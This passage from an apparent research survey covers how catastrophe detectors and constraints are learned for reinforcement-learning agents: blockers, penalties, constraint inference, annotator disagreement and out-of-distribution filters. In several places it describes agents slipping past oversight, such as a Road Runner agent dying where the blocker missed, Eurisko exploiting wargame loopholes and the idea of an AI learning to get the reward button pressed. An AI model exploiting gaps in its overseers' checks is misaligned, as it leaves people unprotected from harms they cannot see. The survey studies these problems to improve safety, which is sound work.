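The borrowed constraint makes the car with better brakes drive as if its brakes were poor. Without the constraint, the car could cover the last 50 metres in 3.75 seconds by holding its speed for 25 metres and then braking hard. With it, the car has to slow down over the whole distance, which takes 5 seconds. The constraint can also make a task impossible. If the car starts 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it is already inside the forbidden set, even though its brakes could stop it 15 metres short of the wall.

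At 20 m/s, the borrowed constraint forbids nothing until the wall is 25 metres away, which is too late for the car with the weaker brakes. Braking at 4 m/s² over 25 metres reduces v² from 400 to 400 − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, so the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The blocker applied its constraint correctly, because every state it allowed was safe for the other car.

A planning agent in the same car avoids the crash. It predicts that from 49 metres away it could not stay out of the forbidden set, so it starts braking at 50 metres, as it would if it knew only where the wall was. The look-ahead that Xu and colleagues added to blocking could in principle have the same effect, if it looked far enough ahead and modelled the brakes accurately.

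Qadri and colleagues are more pessimistic about this case. They agree that a constraint from an extremely agile machine transfers without loss, because such a machine's tube is practically the same as the failure set. But they write that a constraint from a moderately agile machine would make a sluggish one avoid states in which it could have stayed safe. The reasoning behind their lemma suggests otherwise. The sluggish machine's tube already contains the moderately agile machine's tube, so forbidding the smaller tube rules out no state in which the sluggish machine could have stayed safe. The danger, as the braking example shows, is that a blocker reacts too late.

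### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle in wind. Both cars moved forward at 0.6 units per second by default. The agile one could change its speed by up to 1.5 units per second, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. The same numerical limits applied to their turning rates. The wind could push either car at up to 0.6 units per second along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

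The tubes differ because the wind can overpower only the sluggish car. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9 units per second, faster than any wind can push it forward. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the wind can blow it into an obstacle it has not yet touched.

The researchers calculated both tubes from the equations of motion, then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task inference method on about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The learned constraints resembled the calculated tubes, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger, as the theorem predicts. They attributed the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered. They could not easily add more tasks, because the method requires training a new agent for each one.

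This is good evidence that the effect holds outside the idealised proof, but it comes from one obstacle and from demonstrators that were trained programs. Earlier researchers may have overlooked the problem because, according to Qadri and colleagues, studies in this field often use agile systems, whose tubes are almost the same as their failure sets.

### Getting back to the harm

Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which scores states by what will follow from them, and the failure set to a reward function, which scores what happens now. A value function makes it easier to choose an action, but it is out of date as soon as the dynamics change. The failure set is also closer to what people care about, because a car being 24 metres from a wall at 20 m/s matters only because of the crash that follows.

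They propose, but did not test, recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from several machines, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. For the two cars, this would give the 25-metre rule at 20 m/s, because the better car's tube lies entirely inside the other's. Adding more cars with ordinary brakes would hardly help. Reducing the forbidden distance at that speed to one metre would require a car that brakes at 200 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration due to gravity. Machines with different strengths are more useful. A vehicle that brakes badly but steers sharply can escape from some states in which a vehicle with the opposite abilities cannot avoid failure, so the overlap of their tubes can be smaller than either tube.

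Demonstrations of slow, careful parking would also reveal the wall's position almost exactly, because the better car can stop in 14 centimetres at 1.5 m/s. This works only if the program records speed as part of the state and someone has parked near the wall.

An observer who knows the dynamics can also calculate where the harm begins from where people start to avoid it. If hurried drivers travelling at 20 m/s always start braking 25 metres from some point, and their cars brake at 8 m/s², they need all 25 metres to stop, so the harm probably begins at that point. Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of calculation can use a model of the dynamics learned from the demonstrations, as long as the form of the constraint is known. For example, the program can find the position of a wall once a person has specified that the constraint is a wall.

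### Forbidden, or just unattractive?

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what reward the demonstrators were pursuing. Without that knowledge, the observer also can't be sure there was a constraint at all. A driver who never takes the coast road might be obeying a ban or might find the road boring. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the inland road closes, when a bored driver would take the coast road and an obedient one would stay at home.

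*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies a version of this problem in which the observer knows the constraints and must infer the reward. Its smallest example has two actions, which could be a driver's choice between two routes. The fast route is worth 2 points more than the slow one, but a rule limits it to three quarters of all trips. The driver chooses partly at random, as in the maximum entropy model, and would take the fast route 88 per cent of the time without the rule. With the rule, the driver takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time.

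An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer that the fast route is worth only log 3 (about 1.1) points more, because that difference would produce 75 per cent with no rule. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. It could be 2 or 200 and the driver would still stop at the limit, so behaviour under a binding constraint does not show how strongly someone wants what the constraint prevents.

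A second source of ambiguity exists even without constraints. Choose any number η(s) for each state, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + η(s) − γ × the average of η(s′),

where s′ is the next state. Each amount subtracted at one step is paid back at the next, so over an endless run the changes add up to η at the starting state, whatever the agent does. The best policy therefore stays the same. But the average depends on where each action leads. If the dynamics change and the reward does not, the amounts no longer cancel, and two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can recommend different actions.

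Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved how much an observer has to know to rule out such surprises. The inferred reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour after any small change in the dynamics and under any limits on the constraints only if every reward the method might return equals the true one plus a constant. Demonstrations from a single environment are never enough for this unless the observer narrows the possible reward functions beforehand, for example by assuming that only certain places can be rewarding.

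They illustrated this on a grid of 36 squares with limits on how often the agent could visit two regions. The program learned from a perfect record of the expert's behaviour, so a shortage of data could not cause errors. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one on the expert's true objective.

| What the program assumed | Shortfall with the original limits | Shortfall with the limits removed |
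|---|---|---|
| Known limits, rewards only at the edge of the grid | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Known limits, rewards anywhere | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| No limits, rewards only at the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the program wrongly attributed the expert's restraint to a dislike of certain squares. It imitated the expert well, better than in the row above, but produced the worst result of all once the limits were removed. How well a program imitates someone is therefore a poor guide to whether it has separated what they want from what they are not allowed to do.

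### Is a constraint more than a large penalty?

Some researchers have asked whether keeping the constraint separate from the reward is worth the added complexity. A common way to train an agent under a constraint c is to subtract a penalty λc from its reward and raise the weight λ until the violations stop. Constraint inference also has to search for c, so the program runs three nested loops, with the policy adjusted in the innermost, λ in the middle and c in the outermost.

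*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) pointed out that one of these three searches is often redundant. If the program can learn any c, doubling the multiplier on c has the same effect as doubling c itself. The paper proved that the multiplier can be dropped whenever the candidate constraints form a *convex cone*, which here means that every positive multiple of a candidate is also a candidate. The problem then becomes ordinary reward inference with the known part of the reward subtracted. The proof does not cover a classifier whose output must lie between 0 and 1, because multiplying such an output by 10 can take it out of range.

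Hugessen and colleagues tested their simplified method, with some practical improvements, on five simulated robot tasks. It earned more reward before the first violation than an established three-level method, and on most measures it broke the rules in fewer episodes. The researchers did not conclude that the simpler approach is always better, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms and results varied a lot between runs.

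Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that simplifying the constraint to a penalty can cause problems when the setting changes. They agreed that a penalty is easier to learn. Ignoring constants, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for a separate constraint, or 100 times as large when γ = 0.9. But if the rewards change, an agent may gain more by breaking the constraint than it loses to the penalty, as with the forbidden path described earlier.

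They tested this in four grid worlds. After the learning phase, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. Agents with the learned penalty then entered forbidden squares, while agents with the learned constraint came to avoid them and still earned about as much as the expert.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because how an engineer reuses the learned function matters as much as how the program learned it. Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the function as a constraint in the new setting and finding a new penalty weight there, whereas Yue and colleagues tested the penalty at its old weight.

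Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee applies only to absolute bans, and only to actions that are forbidden in both the old setting and the new one. If the ban is instead a limit on average violations, a change in the dynamics can undermine a learned constraint too. Even an absolute ban does not solve the problem of the two cars. At 20 m/s, both cars must stay out of the last 25 metres, and a ban learned from the better car will hold there however large the reward. Between 25 and 50 metres, only the car with the weaker brakes cannot stop in time. The guarantee does not apply there, so that car's safety again depends on whether it plans ahead.

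## How much of what people value does a catastrophe label carry?

An engineer could in principle remove from a detector everything that depends on brakes, tyres and weather, leaving only what concerns the harm itself. Information theory limits how much of that remainder the overseer's labels can have contributed, though most people would assume it came from them.

### Counting the bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one *bit* of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one of them was nearly certain. If a fraction p of the labels mark catastrophes, the average label carries at most

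H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so H was about 0.053. The overseer labelled roughly 20,000 observations to collect 120 catastrophes, which comes to about 1,060 bits, or four bits a minute. A sentence of 130 characters takes up about as much space on a computer.

Most of the 1,060 bits came from the rare blocks. Each block carried 7.4 bits, or about 885 in total, while the other 19,800 labels carried about 170 bits between them. After the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and the average label would have carried 0.00018 bits, about 300 times less. The 1,060 figure is itself an overestimate, because successive frames of a game look almost the same and anyone could guess most labels from the previous one.

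Whether 1,060 bits is a lot depends on what the learner already assumes. The blocker's image had 105 rows of pixels, so picking the row where the forbidden zone begins takes less than 7 bits. A learner that considered only such rules would have had far more information than it needed. But the blocker was a neural network, and the dimensions that Saunders and colleagues list imply roughly 20,000 adjustable weights, about 20 for every bit. Many settings of those weights would fit all the labels but classify other images differently. Which setting the training finds depends on the network's design, for example on its filters, which detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen. The recorded images also add information, but about the game and the agent's habits rather than what the overseer objects to.

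### What avoiding interventions leaves open

A count of bits does not show whether the information is about anything important. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) measures something closer to importance. It studies *emergency-stop* learning, in which a supervisor can halt a robot but gives no other feedback. Unlike the Atari agents, which still received the game's score, this robot has no reward except what it can infer from the stops.

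Their account starts by describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies, d(s, a), are the coordinates of a point. A robot may choose at random between two policies, so every mixture of two achievable points is achievable too. All the points together therefore form a solid with flat sides, like a cut gemstone but usually with many more than three dimensions. If the supervisor stops action a in state s with probability φ(s, a), the rate of stops under a policy is

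I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a).

This is a linear function, so the policies with the fewest stops make up one face of the gemstone (a whole side, an edge or a single corner). The face is a single corner if the supervisor stops everything except the best action, and very large if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state.

Pronovost and colleagues define the *informativeness* of the stops by how much the true reward r still varies on that face:

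spread = the maximum of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r(s, a), for any d and d′ on the face.

A small spread means the stops are informative. If the spread is at most ε, every policy on the face is within ε of the best one there, so it hardly matters which the robot adopts. If the face contains more than one point, no rule for choosing among them works for all rewards, because whichever point is chosen, another is better under some reward.

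Suppose a spacecraft can land, hover or crash, with true rewards of 100, 0 and −100. If a supervisor stops only crashes, the spacecraft can still land, hover or mix the two, which leaves a spread of 100 in true reward. If the supervisor also stops long hovering, only landing is left and the spread is zero.

Something similar happened in a simulation. The supervisor, a short program, stopped a lander that was descending too fast near the ground. An earlier method called RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, did so by keeping the lander away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), landed successfully. It starts from an imperfect policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, and it looks for a policy π that maximises

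Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ωD(π, π₀)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices in the current state and ω is a small weight. In effect, the agent avoids stops first and otherwise behaves as much like π₀ as it can.

In most of the experiments, the simulated supervisor stopped any action whose value was more than B below the best action's, the same kind of rule that Abel and colleagues analysed for blocking. As B rises, the supervisor tolerates more mistakes and each stop gives less information about the task. RLIF did well when B was low and got worse as B rose, while RIFT improved on its starting policy throughout. Someone who intervenes only against catastrophes has a very high B, so catastrophe labels are close to the least informative kind.

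The researchers also made the stops late or unreliable. The table gives the share of attempts in which the lander succeeded. RLIF's results typically varied between runs by about 0.2 either way.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on time | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80 per cent of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
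| Misses 99 per cent of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stops 80 per cent of good flights needlessly | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Stops 99 per cent of good flights needlessly | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RIFT's starting policies imitated an expert trained on the true reward, so they already contained the information that the goal was to land. RIFT's success therefore should not be credited to the stops. When Pronovost and colleagues instead started with a policy that had learned only from stops, that policy succeeded in almost half of its attempts, and further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference.

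A large face is an advantage for a device that only has to prevent disasters, because it leaves the agent free to pursue whatever goal someone else has given it. But it also means the labels contain very little information about what that goal should be.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no label leaves out much about the disasters themselves, including how bad they are. A scratched door and a dead pedestrian get the same label if the overseer blocks both. How often the label is applied does not make up for this, because that depends on what supervisors notice. Pronovost and colleagues note that if a supervisor misses a fraction of the cases that call for a stop, the average penalty shrinks by that fraction. An agent would therefore learn a penalty for a gas leak that supervisors notice half the time that is only half as large as the penalty for a dropped plate that they always notice.

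The blocker's score estimates how likely the overseer was to block an action, not how severe the harm would be. This matters when every option is dangerous. The Road Runner program always let through the action with the lowest score, so a car built the same way might choose the accident that looked least like its training examples rather than the least harmful one.

Defining a catastrophe as an outcome that is unacceptable whatever the circumstances also removes any information about trade-offs. Labels based on this definition cannot show how much delay people would accept to cut the outcome's probability from one in a million to one in ten million. Yet anyone who drives to work accepts some chance of killing someone, and a car that accepted no such risk could never drive.

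A label also doesn't include the overseer's reasons. The overseer could add explanations, as Saunders and colleagues suggested, but these could be wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision and may invent a justification afterwards.

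Finally, the label does not identify who would suffer the harm. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images, participants rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others. White participants, for example, gave average scores of 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for other people. A single question about whether an image is harmful would have mixed participants' judgments about themselves with their guesses about other people.

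Such guesses can err in both directions. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings of toxic language by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders more often missed harm that members saw when the content was about Asian people, but more often saw harm that members didn't when it was about women, Jewish people and several other groups. An overseer who has never used a wheelchair might similarly let a delivery robot park across a ramp.

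### What the designer adds

A working detector needs answers to many of these questions, so the designer supplies them, usually as settings chosen to make training work.

| Setting | Example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty | λ = 40 on Lipton and colleagues' hill, where a step earns at most 1 | A fall costs as much as at least 40 steps of reward |
| Blocking threshold | Saunders and colleagues raised it until the agent could learn | How many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one catastrophe |
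| Weight of examples | Saunders and colleagues gave all the blocked examples together the same weight as all the allowed ones in two games | With one block in 166, a miss counts as much as 165 false alarms |
| Nominal reward | Scobee and Sastry suggest "minimise time to the goal" for a simple model | What people want when nothing is forbidden |

The figure of 40, for example, sets how much climbing makes up for a fall, but no one who watched the player fall was asked for it. In every experiment, Lipton and colleagues also raised the penalty gradually from zero, because this made training more stable. The agent was therefore penalized less for early falls than for later ones, although nobody thought the early falls were less serious.

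Some of the additions are harder to spot, such as the number β in Scobee and Sastry's maximum entropy model. It multiplies the reward and represents how closely people stick to their task. At β = 0 people act at random, and as β grows they get closer to optimising perfectly. Scobee and Sastry left β out of their formulas because it can be absorbed into the scale of the reward, so whoever sets that scale also sets β.

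The assumed value of β, which represents how strongly people prefer short walks, can decide whether the algorithm forbids something. In the earlier example of three routes to a village, the algorithm assumed β = 1 and narrowly forbade the long route, which crossed a minefield. With β = 2 and the same travellers and mines, forbidding that route would improve the match with the travellers' behaviour by only 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would leave the route open.

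Lipton and colleagues define an avoidable catastrophe partly by their premise that the best policy stays away from danger. "Best" means best according to the reward, so the definition depends on the judgment of whoever chose the reward. If the agent in Seaquest was gaining points by sacrificing lives, as the researchers suspected, then losing a life might not have been a catastrophe by their definition, although they had labelled it as one.

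Most of these choices are reasonable, and researchers have to choose something. But someone who inspects only the finished detector cannot tell which parts came from the overseer and which came from a researcher trying to get training to converge.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments mostly did not address what people value. Saunders and colleagues stipulated what would count as a catastrophe in each Atari game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen, which is not a bad move in the ordinary game. The overseers were two of the people who had made the rule, and they were applying it rather than judging by their own values.

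In Lipton and colleagues' games, the game's own counter could supply the labels for lost lives without a person. In much of the work on inferring constraints, the "expert" was a program trained on a reward and a rule that the researchers had written. Pronovost and colleagues also used a program as the supervisor. Scobee and Sastry used sixteen human volunteers, who walked around an obstacle, but their behaviour could show only that people prefer to avoid obstacles.

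Researchers have a good reason for working this way, because they need to know where the boundary is to check whether a detector has learned it correctly. Pronovost and colleagues add that it is hard to control precisely how human subjects intervene, which is what their theory made predictions about. The results are good evidence that a program can learn a boundary that someone has already drawn, but almost no evidence about whether people could draw the right boundary by reacting to one situation at a time.

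When the researchers repaired the Road Runner blocker, they could recognise a wrong label because the rule was simply not to lose a life on the first level. If the rule had been to avoid whatever the residents of a street would find intolerable, they could not have checked the labels this way, and a label that looked like a mistake might have been somebody's considered opinion.

Driving records such as those from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai contain ordinary people's reactions to real risks, but mix them with corrections for missed turnings.

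### Is recognising a catastrophe a simple judgment?

There is so little direct evidence that the disagreement about how much of people's values a label carries rests largely on argument. One side holds that a label requires only a judgment that almost anyone could make without a theory of what matters in life. People who disagree about politics, religion and parenting still agree that a car should not run over a pedestrian.

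In *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) built a general scheme on a judgment of this kind. During training, a judge looks at transcripts of what an agent observed and did, and marks the catastrophic ones. The judge should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect it to cope. The agent cannot consult the judge while acting, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

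The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has acted in the real world. Labels on these transcripts could also carry more information. If a second program proposed situations in which the agent's behaviour was catastrophic half the time, each label could carry a full bit, about 19 times as much as in Pong.

A reader commenting on Christiano's post points out that if the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decision, including whether the agent could have known that something bad would follow. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, for example, the judge has to decide how slowly a careful driver would have been going. Courts spend a lot of time on such questions and do not always agree on the answers.

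Christiano also accepts that a human judge is not enough for a powerful system, whose actions might be catastrophic but look inoffensive. The judge would then have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

This problem affects ordinary interventions too. An overseer can block only the actions they notice. The labels therefore fit the rule "avoid harm that the overseer would notice" at least as well as the rule "avoid harm", and more labels from the same overseer cannot distinguish the two. A weak agent will behave much the same under either rule, but an agent that can find harms people overlook will behave differently depending on which rule it learned.

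The opposing view is that even a label that looks easy depends on the overseer's whole outlook. The entry *value laden* gives the example of a cancer cure without important side effects. If the cure raised the level of a thyroid hormone by 5 per cent, probably nobody would care. If it raised serotonin by 5 per cent and this changed the patient's emotional state, most people would care a great deal. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still fail to identify which one matters, because that can't be determined from measurements of the body.

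The same entry describes programmers who teach an AI the category "person" from examples but never think to include a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By most physical measures the brain is more like a rock than a living human, so a classifier would probably treat it as a thing. People who consider the case raise the possibility that someone might still be alive in there. That possibility played no part in any of the training examples, so the labels don't show how the overseer would have judged the frozen brain.

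*Nearest unblocked strategy*, another entry on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that when people forbid one way of reaching a goal, an agent will often choose the most similar method that the ban doesn't cover. An AI told to make people happy, but not by giving them heroin, may find another drug with much the same effect. According to the entry, this is likely when the agent searches for whatever serves its goal, there are too many nearby options to list, and the agent has no complete account of what people value. The problem does not arise in noughts and crosses, where anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it.

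An early example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. A reader quotes his account in a comment on the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Eurisko exploited a rule that let damaged ships change places with support vessels at the rear. The organisers changed the rule for 1982, but the revision created more loopholes than it closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow down the fleet.

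The Atari results fit this argument quite well. Pong resembles noughts and crosses because there is only one way to enter the zone, and the blocker never failed. In Road Runner there were many ways to die, and the agent found one that the blocker missed. However, much of the failure was ordinary error, since correcting the labels removed 95 per cent of those deaths without adding any information about human values.

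The post about patches discusses whether a learner could close the gaps by itself. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one and a red one, and each time the owner adds another rule. It would be better if the robot worked out what the rules had in common and stopped breaking vases. Even the first rule requires some generalising, because the next white vase will stand somewhere else in a different light. The hope is that with enough varied examples an AI might infer quite distant prohibitions, such as one on imprisoning small children, but the post leaves open whether this is possible.

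One commenter objects that no child whose grandfather shouts about a white vase concludes that breaking the blue ones is acceptable. That is true, but the child already knows that people own things and get upset when those things break. The shout gives the child no more information than it gives the robot, but the child has far fewer plausible interpretations to choose from. How much a label can teach therefore depends on what the learner already knows, which is one reason for interest in models that have learned a good deal about human values from text.

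Another comment notes that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is often simpler than the behaviour they meant to encourage.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on safety margins. A detector does not have to learn exactly what people mind if it can use a simpler, wider boundary that includes all of it. *Value laden* itself takes this approach when it suggests telling an AI to minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with a person, since "any effect" is easier to define than "any bad effect".

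Suppose an agent can use 1,000 chemicals and 50 of them would do unacceptable harm. Specifying which 50 takes about 282 bits. If all of them belong to one of five families of 200, ruling out that family takes only 2.3 bits, but it also rules out 150 harmless chemicals. If the 50 are spread evenly across the families, ruling out one family isn't enough, and a cautious agent would have to give up all 1,000.

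The thin view is therefore most plausible where disasters share a physical feature that a program can measure, as collisions and falls do, and where people can do without the harmless options close to those disasters. It is much less plausible for drugs, or for anything that does harm through people's feelings and beliefs.

### When the labellers disagree

If recognising a catastrophe took only a thin judgment, different people should give the same labels. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for crashes and falls, where agreement is probably high. Plenty of data exists for harmful text, and it shows low agreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports on a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item, where agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect). In another dataset, agreement on whether a text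 was polite was 0.44.

Age, sex and ethnicity explain only part of this, and in the safety dataset they were weak predictors of how someone would rate an item. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. It also found that culture still matters, even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences. This partly supports the idea that a label draws on a person's wider outlook, but the evidence comes from judgments about words, and such judgments are likely to be the most contested.

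Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement among labellers, only one of which is a difference in values. Some labellers misunderstand the task, for example by rating a user's question when they should rate only the AI's reply, and need better training. Some instructions are ambiguous and need clearer wording, such as a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether quoting it in a lesson is allowed. And some labellers understand the instructions but hold different views about what is harmful, which calls for public deliberation. The usual practice of taking a majority vote treats all three causes alike.

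To tell them apart, Oesterling and colleagues model each labeller separately. A language model produces a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition. A program then marks which concepts appear in a text, about ten on average, without deciding whether they are harmful. A simple model learns from one person's past labels how much each concept counts towards "unsafe". It treats a text as safe until the concepts in it provide enough evidence otherwise, and no concept can make a text safer. Two people's models can differ only in how they weigh the same concepts.

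This is the nearest anyone has come to separating the factual part of a safety label from the value part. The models predicted more than 80 per cent of the labels given by AI systems, and when applied to human ratings they showed systematic differences in what demographic groups prioritised. The separation isn't perfect, because the list written by the language model already depends on a judgement about what is relevant to safety, and no rater's model can include a concern that the list omits.

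A catastrophe detector also needs a rule for combining conflicting labels. Suppose that five people judge each action, and that each independently flags 70 per cent of real catastrophes and 5 per cent of harmless actions. A majority vote catches 84 per cent of catastrophes with almost no false alarms. Blocking whenever anyone objects catches 99.8 per cent, but it also stops 23 per cent of harmless actions. This calculation assumes that when the five disagree, some of them are wrong. If they all saw the same thing but some minded it less, there is no error for the voting rule to correct, and whoever chooses the rule decides whose objections count.

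## What do learned detectors do in states nobody judged?

Even if everyone agreed on every label, the labels would cover only the situations someone judged. A detector must also classify the rest, and how far we can trust the result depends on why the situation is new.

### Four ways a state can be new

The easiest case is a familiar danger in a new setting, such as a pedestrian on a road where the car has never driven. A new kind of danger is harder. If a learner driver has only met traffic and kerbs, the instructor's interventions contain no information about flooded fords. An agent also visits some states because the detector is wrong about them, such as the corner where the Road Runner agent kept dying. Finally, the overseer cannot see some harms. If a delivery robot cracks a gas pipe behind a wall, a person watching it will see nothing wrong and record the action as safe.

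The table shows what three kinds of detector could do about each case in principle.

| Unseen state | Blocker | Fear model | Safe set built from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar danger, new setting | Catches it if it looks similar enough | Catches it if it looks similar enough | Forbids it if the features record it |
| New kind of danger | Catches it only by luck | Learns it after the first accident | Forbids it if the features record it |
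| State reached through the detector's error | Needs new labels | Learns it after the first accident | Forbids it if the features record it |
| Harm the overseer cannot perceive | Misses it | Learns it if the harm soon becomes visible | Forbids it only if the features record it and the demonstrators avoided it anyway |

The fear model does better than the blocker in two rows because it keeps training while the agent learns, but it needs an accident for each lesson. Lindner and colleagues build the safe set in the last column from mixtures of demonstrations. Most other methods of inferring constraints behave more like a blocker because they are designed to forbid as little as possible, so they may leave open a deadly route that nobody wanted to take.

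### Permitting or forbidding the unfamiliar

A blocker stops an action only when something in the input raises its score above the threshold, so it usually permits actions in unfamiliar states. However, a neural network can give an unfamiliar image a high score for no good reason.

Detectors that predict future states can make the same mistake. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a world model trained without examples of a car entering a forbidden rectangle predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe place outside it. A filter relying only on this prediction would not stop the car.

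The opposite approach is to forbid whatever the evidence does not show to be safe. Lindner and colleagues did this with a safe set built from demonstrations of driving among very defensive drivers, which they then used among very aggressive ones. Every policy the program found inside the set was safe. A program that copied the demonstrators' driving exactly was unsafe, presumably because a manoeuvre that works when others give way can fail when they don't. The set restricts only the feature totals, so the program could find new ways of staying within them.

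If a detector forbids unfamiliar states, the program may have no permitted action, as when Lindner and colleagues' car stayed at the junction. Stopping is harmless there, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could kill someone. Such a detector therefore needs a fallback that is known to be safe, and a robot halfway through an operation may not have one.

Researchers studying uncertainty-aware filters measured the drawbacks of both policies on one task. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. One filter acted only on failures it had learned to recognise. The other also used several networks that each predicted the next state, and it treated an action as leading to failure if their predictions differed by more than a threshold. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

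| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Permits the unfamiliar | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Treats the unfamiliar as failure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

A filter that treated unfamiliar states as failures prevented a third of the failures that the permissive filter let through, but it overrode the robot five times as often and left more attempts unfinished. One attempt in five still failed. Networks can agree and all be wrong, and the researchers note that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states.

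The threshold for disagreement is also a weak point. The researchers set it from familiar data so that the filter would rarely flag a familiar action, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many new dangers the filter will catch. In a simpler driving test where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and accepted 93 per cent of safe ones. When the researchers loosened the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43 per cent of the unsafe states. The test also favoured the filter, because the places missing from the data were the dangerous ones, while in a real city most of the streets missing from a car's training data are safe.

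### Familiar dangers in new places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of whether agents avoid known dangers in new surroundings. The agents moved around 5-by-5 grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. They gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for touching the lava. In the harder version, an agent at first saw only the squares around it and had to uncover the rest of the map. The researchers trained agents on one set of maps and tested them on another, where running out of time was acceptable but touching the lava was a catastrophe.

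Ordinary agents that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new maps, even after training on 1,000 maps. Two changes helped. One was to average the value estimates of nine networks, trained separately from different starting points. In one example, the agent would have stepped into lava if it had followed a single network, but the average of all nine steered it away. The other was to add a blocker that learned, without human involvement, from catastrophes recorded during training. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent proposed its next choice, and the episode ended if the blocker rejected every action.

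Both changes reduced catastrophes, including with very few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new maps than the ordinary agent. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the blocker was too cautious and ended some episodes that the agent could have completed.

They then tested CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They simplified the game so that lava was the only obstacle and trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the five, by majority vote or by averaging, did not significantly reduce the number of falls into lava on new levels. They did not report a blocker for this game. Combining agents probably didn't help because these falls, unlike the catastrophes on the grid, are not locally avoidable: the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in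 the air.

The five agents' disagreement was still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues scored each moment by

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the agents' estimates of how well the game will go, σ is the spread of those estimates, and α and β are weights. After training on 10 levels, a score that included the spread predicted a fall at the next step better than one that used only the average. The advantage shrank when the researchers tried to predict ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. They proposed using such a score to call for human help. In CoinRun, however, an agent one step from the lava is usually already falling, so nobody could save it.

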